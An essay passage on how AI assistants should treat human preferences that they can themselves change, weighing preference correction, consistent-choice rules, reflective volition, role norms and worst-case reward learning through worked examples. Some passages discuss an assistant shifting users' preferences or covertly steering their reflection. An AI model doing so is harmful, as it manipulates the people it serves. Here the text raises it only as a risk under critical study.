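Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. He originally values each step in which his AI system leaves him alone at 10, and each step in which it shows him conspiracy theories at −100. If it shows him some, he becomes a believer, and then values being left alone at −100 and being shown more at 100. Suppose the system scores each step by the values Bob holds at that step. Over three steps, leaving him alone scores 30, and showing him conspiracy theories in all three scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100.

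Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the sofa. Her AI trainer can leave her alone, which she values at 10, or nudge her to exercise, which she values at −100. If it nudges her, she feels energetic and now values the nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100.

Most people would probably say that the system should leave Bob alone, and many would say that the trainer should nudge Diana. But the numbers and the possible changes are the same in both cases. Any rule that uses only these must treat both cases the same way, so it will contradict at least one of those judgments.

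We could add more detail to the model, such as whether the system deceived the person or whether she had asked for help changing. Carroll and colleagues agree that this could distinguish the two cases in principle, but doubt that developers could collect everything relevant. Letting people say how they want their preferences to change would help. If Diana signed up for the trainer because she wanted to become someone who exercises, that is a good reason to nudge her, but the table of values doesn't include it. Here too, behaviour and ratings can't determine what the system should aim at without a normative assumption.

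### Correcting people's mistakes

One response is to aim at what people would prefer if they didn't make errors. The best argument for this is that people often want it themselves. If someone regrets their spending, for example, an assistant that treats every mistaken purchase as what they want won't help them.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticize the assumption behind this approach. They argue that economists who correct people's preferences treat a person as a rational agent trapped inside an error-prone psychological shell, and try to work out what the inner agent would choose. They object that psychologists have given no reason to believe such an agent exists.

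Their argument uses a well-known cafeteria example. Suppose a customer takes whichever comes first in the display, cake or fruit. Even if she had perfect memory, unlimited attention and complete self-control, the display might still affect which she wants. Being more tempted by the first option isn't a mistake in reasoning, so removing all her mistakes may not reveal a stable preference.

I find this convincing for the dessert, and it fits the evidence that people construct many preferences when asked. It is less convincing for false beliefs. The gambler who expected tails after three heads was wrong about coins, and we can correct her without any theory of her inner self. The same goes for Ruth if she overspends because she misremembers her balance. But if she knows her balance and wants different things on payday and on Friday night, there may be no error to correct. Sugden's alternative,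 developed in other work, is to value people's opportunities to get what they want, whether or not their wants are consistent. On this view, the assistant might offer Ruth a way to lock her savings but leave the choice to her.

### Relying only on consistent choices

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2009) proposed a way to judge what is good for people without deciding what they really want. Their rule ranks one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when both are available, whatever the frame. A *frame* is a feature of the situation, such as the order of the options, that can affect a person's choice but shouldn't matter to someone choosing on her behalf.

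If Ruth prefers the Italian restaurant to the Thai one both on payday and on Friday night, the assistant can conclude that the Italian is better for her. If she chooses saving on payday and dinner on Friday, the rule doesn't rank the two options. This approach is appealing because it needs no inner agent and doesn't favour either of Ruth's conflicting choices. Bernheim and Rangel also showed that, under weak conditions, the resulting rankings are never circular.

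The main objection to the rule is that it gives no answer in the cases where people most need help. The rule is also fragile, because it requires that a person never chooses the worse option. If Ruth picks the wrong restaurant by accident 2% of the time, there is only a 13% chance that she will make 100 choices without a slip. Anyone applying the rule would therefore have to decide how much noise to tolerate.

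Bernheim and Rangel do allow an observer to ignore some choices, for example if there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options. This makes the rule more useful but brings back the question of what counts as a mistake. The rule would also treat an error that a person makes in every frame as a preference. If an assistant looks only at recent choices, it could resolve Ruth's conflict by promoting restaurants until she chooses them on payday too.

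### What people would want on reflection

Another proposal is to aim at what people would want if they thought about it under better conditions. In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a version for humanity as a whole, which he called *coherent extrapolated volition*. It aims at what we would want if we knew more, thought faster and were more like the people we wish we were. Philosophers had already suggested similar standards for moral judgement, such as Roderick Firth's 1952 account of an ideal observer who knows all the facts and can vividly imagine everyone's experience.

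Aiming at what people would want after reflection is attractive because it lets them outgrow their present views without the system imposing someone else's. A patient who holds harmful beliefs about himself would presumably reject them if he understood them better. Reflection could also distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, if Bob would be horrified to learn how he came to believe in conspiracies and Diana would be pleased to learn why she started exercising.

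But nobody can ask a perfectly informed version of Ruth what she wants, so the system has to predict her answer, and nobody can check the prediction. There may also be more than one answer. Ruth may reach one conclusion if she reads a book about retiring early and then a chef's memoir, and another if she reads the memoir first. Somebody also has to decide which changes would improve her thinking. More knowledge seems an obvious improvement, but it is less clear whether she should be calmer, more patient or more like the person she wishes she were.

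A modest version is much easier to defend. An assistant could ask Ruth about her spending when she is rested and has her bank statement in front of her, and give those answers more weight than what she does late on Friday. This is risky because the assistant also chooses what to show her, and she may not notice if it is steering her reflection. Glickman and Sharot's participants became more accurate with an accurate program and more biased with a biased one, and they misjudged how much each had affected them.

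### Following the norms of a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are the wrong target. They propose that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, which everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on. A general assistant, for example, would aim to be a good assistant, which is not the same as satisfying whatever its user currently prefers.

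We already treat human advisers this way. A good accountant tells her client the truth about his finances, keeps his affairs private and takes no secret payments from people who want his money. She doesn't try to maximise his satisfaction, and she doesn't need a complete theory of what he wants. Similar norms could forbid Ruth's assistant to cultivate her taste for restaurants, even if she would later be glad that it had. These norms would still apply when her preferences changed.

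However, norms can be vague in the cases that cause trouble. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, then asks it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. A norm that it should act like a good assistant doesn't determine which request it should honour. Stakeholders could agree on a specific rule, such as a day's delay before she can cancel an earlier instruction, but to do so they would have to weigh her earlier wishes against her later ones.

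People may also fail to agree on norms for AI systems, or the most powerful among them may get their way. And if AI systems can shift people's preferences, they can presumably shift people's views about how AI systems should behave. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their paper as a broad research agenda and don't claim a decisive argument. I think norms are the most practical of these proposals for a system with a narrow job, because a century or more of professional ethics has settled many of the easy cases. Norms are much less developed for an assistant that helps with everything.

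### Acting well in the worst case

If the evidence fits several reward functions, a system could keep them all and choose a plan that does tolerably well under each. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that most existing methods instead pick one of them more or less arbitrarily and treat it as the truth. They propose finding the largest loss that each plan could cause under any reward function in the set, then choosing the plan for which this loss is smallest:

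best plan = the one with the smallest (largest loss under any reward function that fits the evidence)

Suppose the evidence about Ruth fits two accounts. In one, putting the $300 into savings is worth 5 to her and spending it on meals out is worth 4. In the other, saving is worth 2 and meals out are worth 6. An assistant that assumes the first account will save everything, and Ruth will lose 4 if the second is true. If it puts 80% of the money towards meals and saves the rest, she will lose 0.8 whichever is true. (This assumes that half the money brings half the value.)

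The drawback is that one far-fetched possibility can dominate the decision. Suppose the assistant can't quite rule out that Ruth is about to lose her flat, in which case saving is worth 10 and meals out are worth nothing. The safest plan then puts only 29% towards meals, and the possible loss rises to 2.9. The rule ignores how unlikely this is because it is meant for cases where nobody knows the probabilities. If the assistant has some idea of them, it should use that information.

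Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that even the safest plan may be too risky, so they suggest calculating its worst possible loss before using it. If the loss is too large, developers need to collect more evidence or accept a weaker guarantee. If developers used behaviour alone and assumed nothing about errors, the guarantee would again be no better than the one from tossing a coin.

The method also assumes that the person has one fixed but unknown reward function. We could extend it to changing preferences by treating Ruth's preferences in January, June and December as three candidates. If the assistant must choose the same option for every month, the largest monthly loss is 7 for saving, 5 for cooking and 4 for eating out. The cautious rule chooses eating out, because the enthusiast that the assistant could create has the strongest feelings. If we leave her out, the largest losses are 3,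 2 and 4, so the rule chooses cooking for friends. But to leave her out, we have to decide that the assistant has no right to turn Ruth into an enthusiast, which is the same kind of judgement we needed to tell Bob from Diana.
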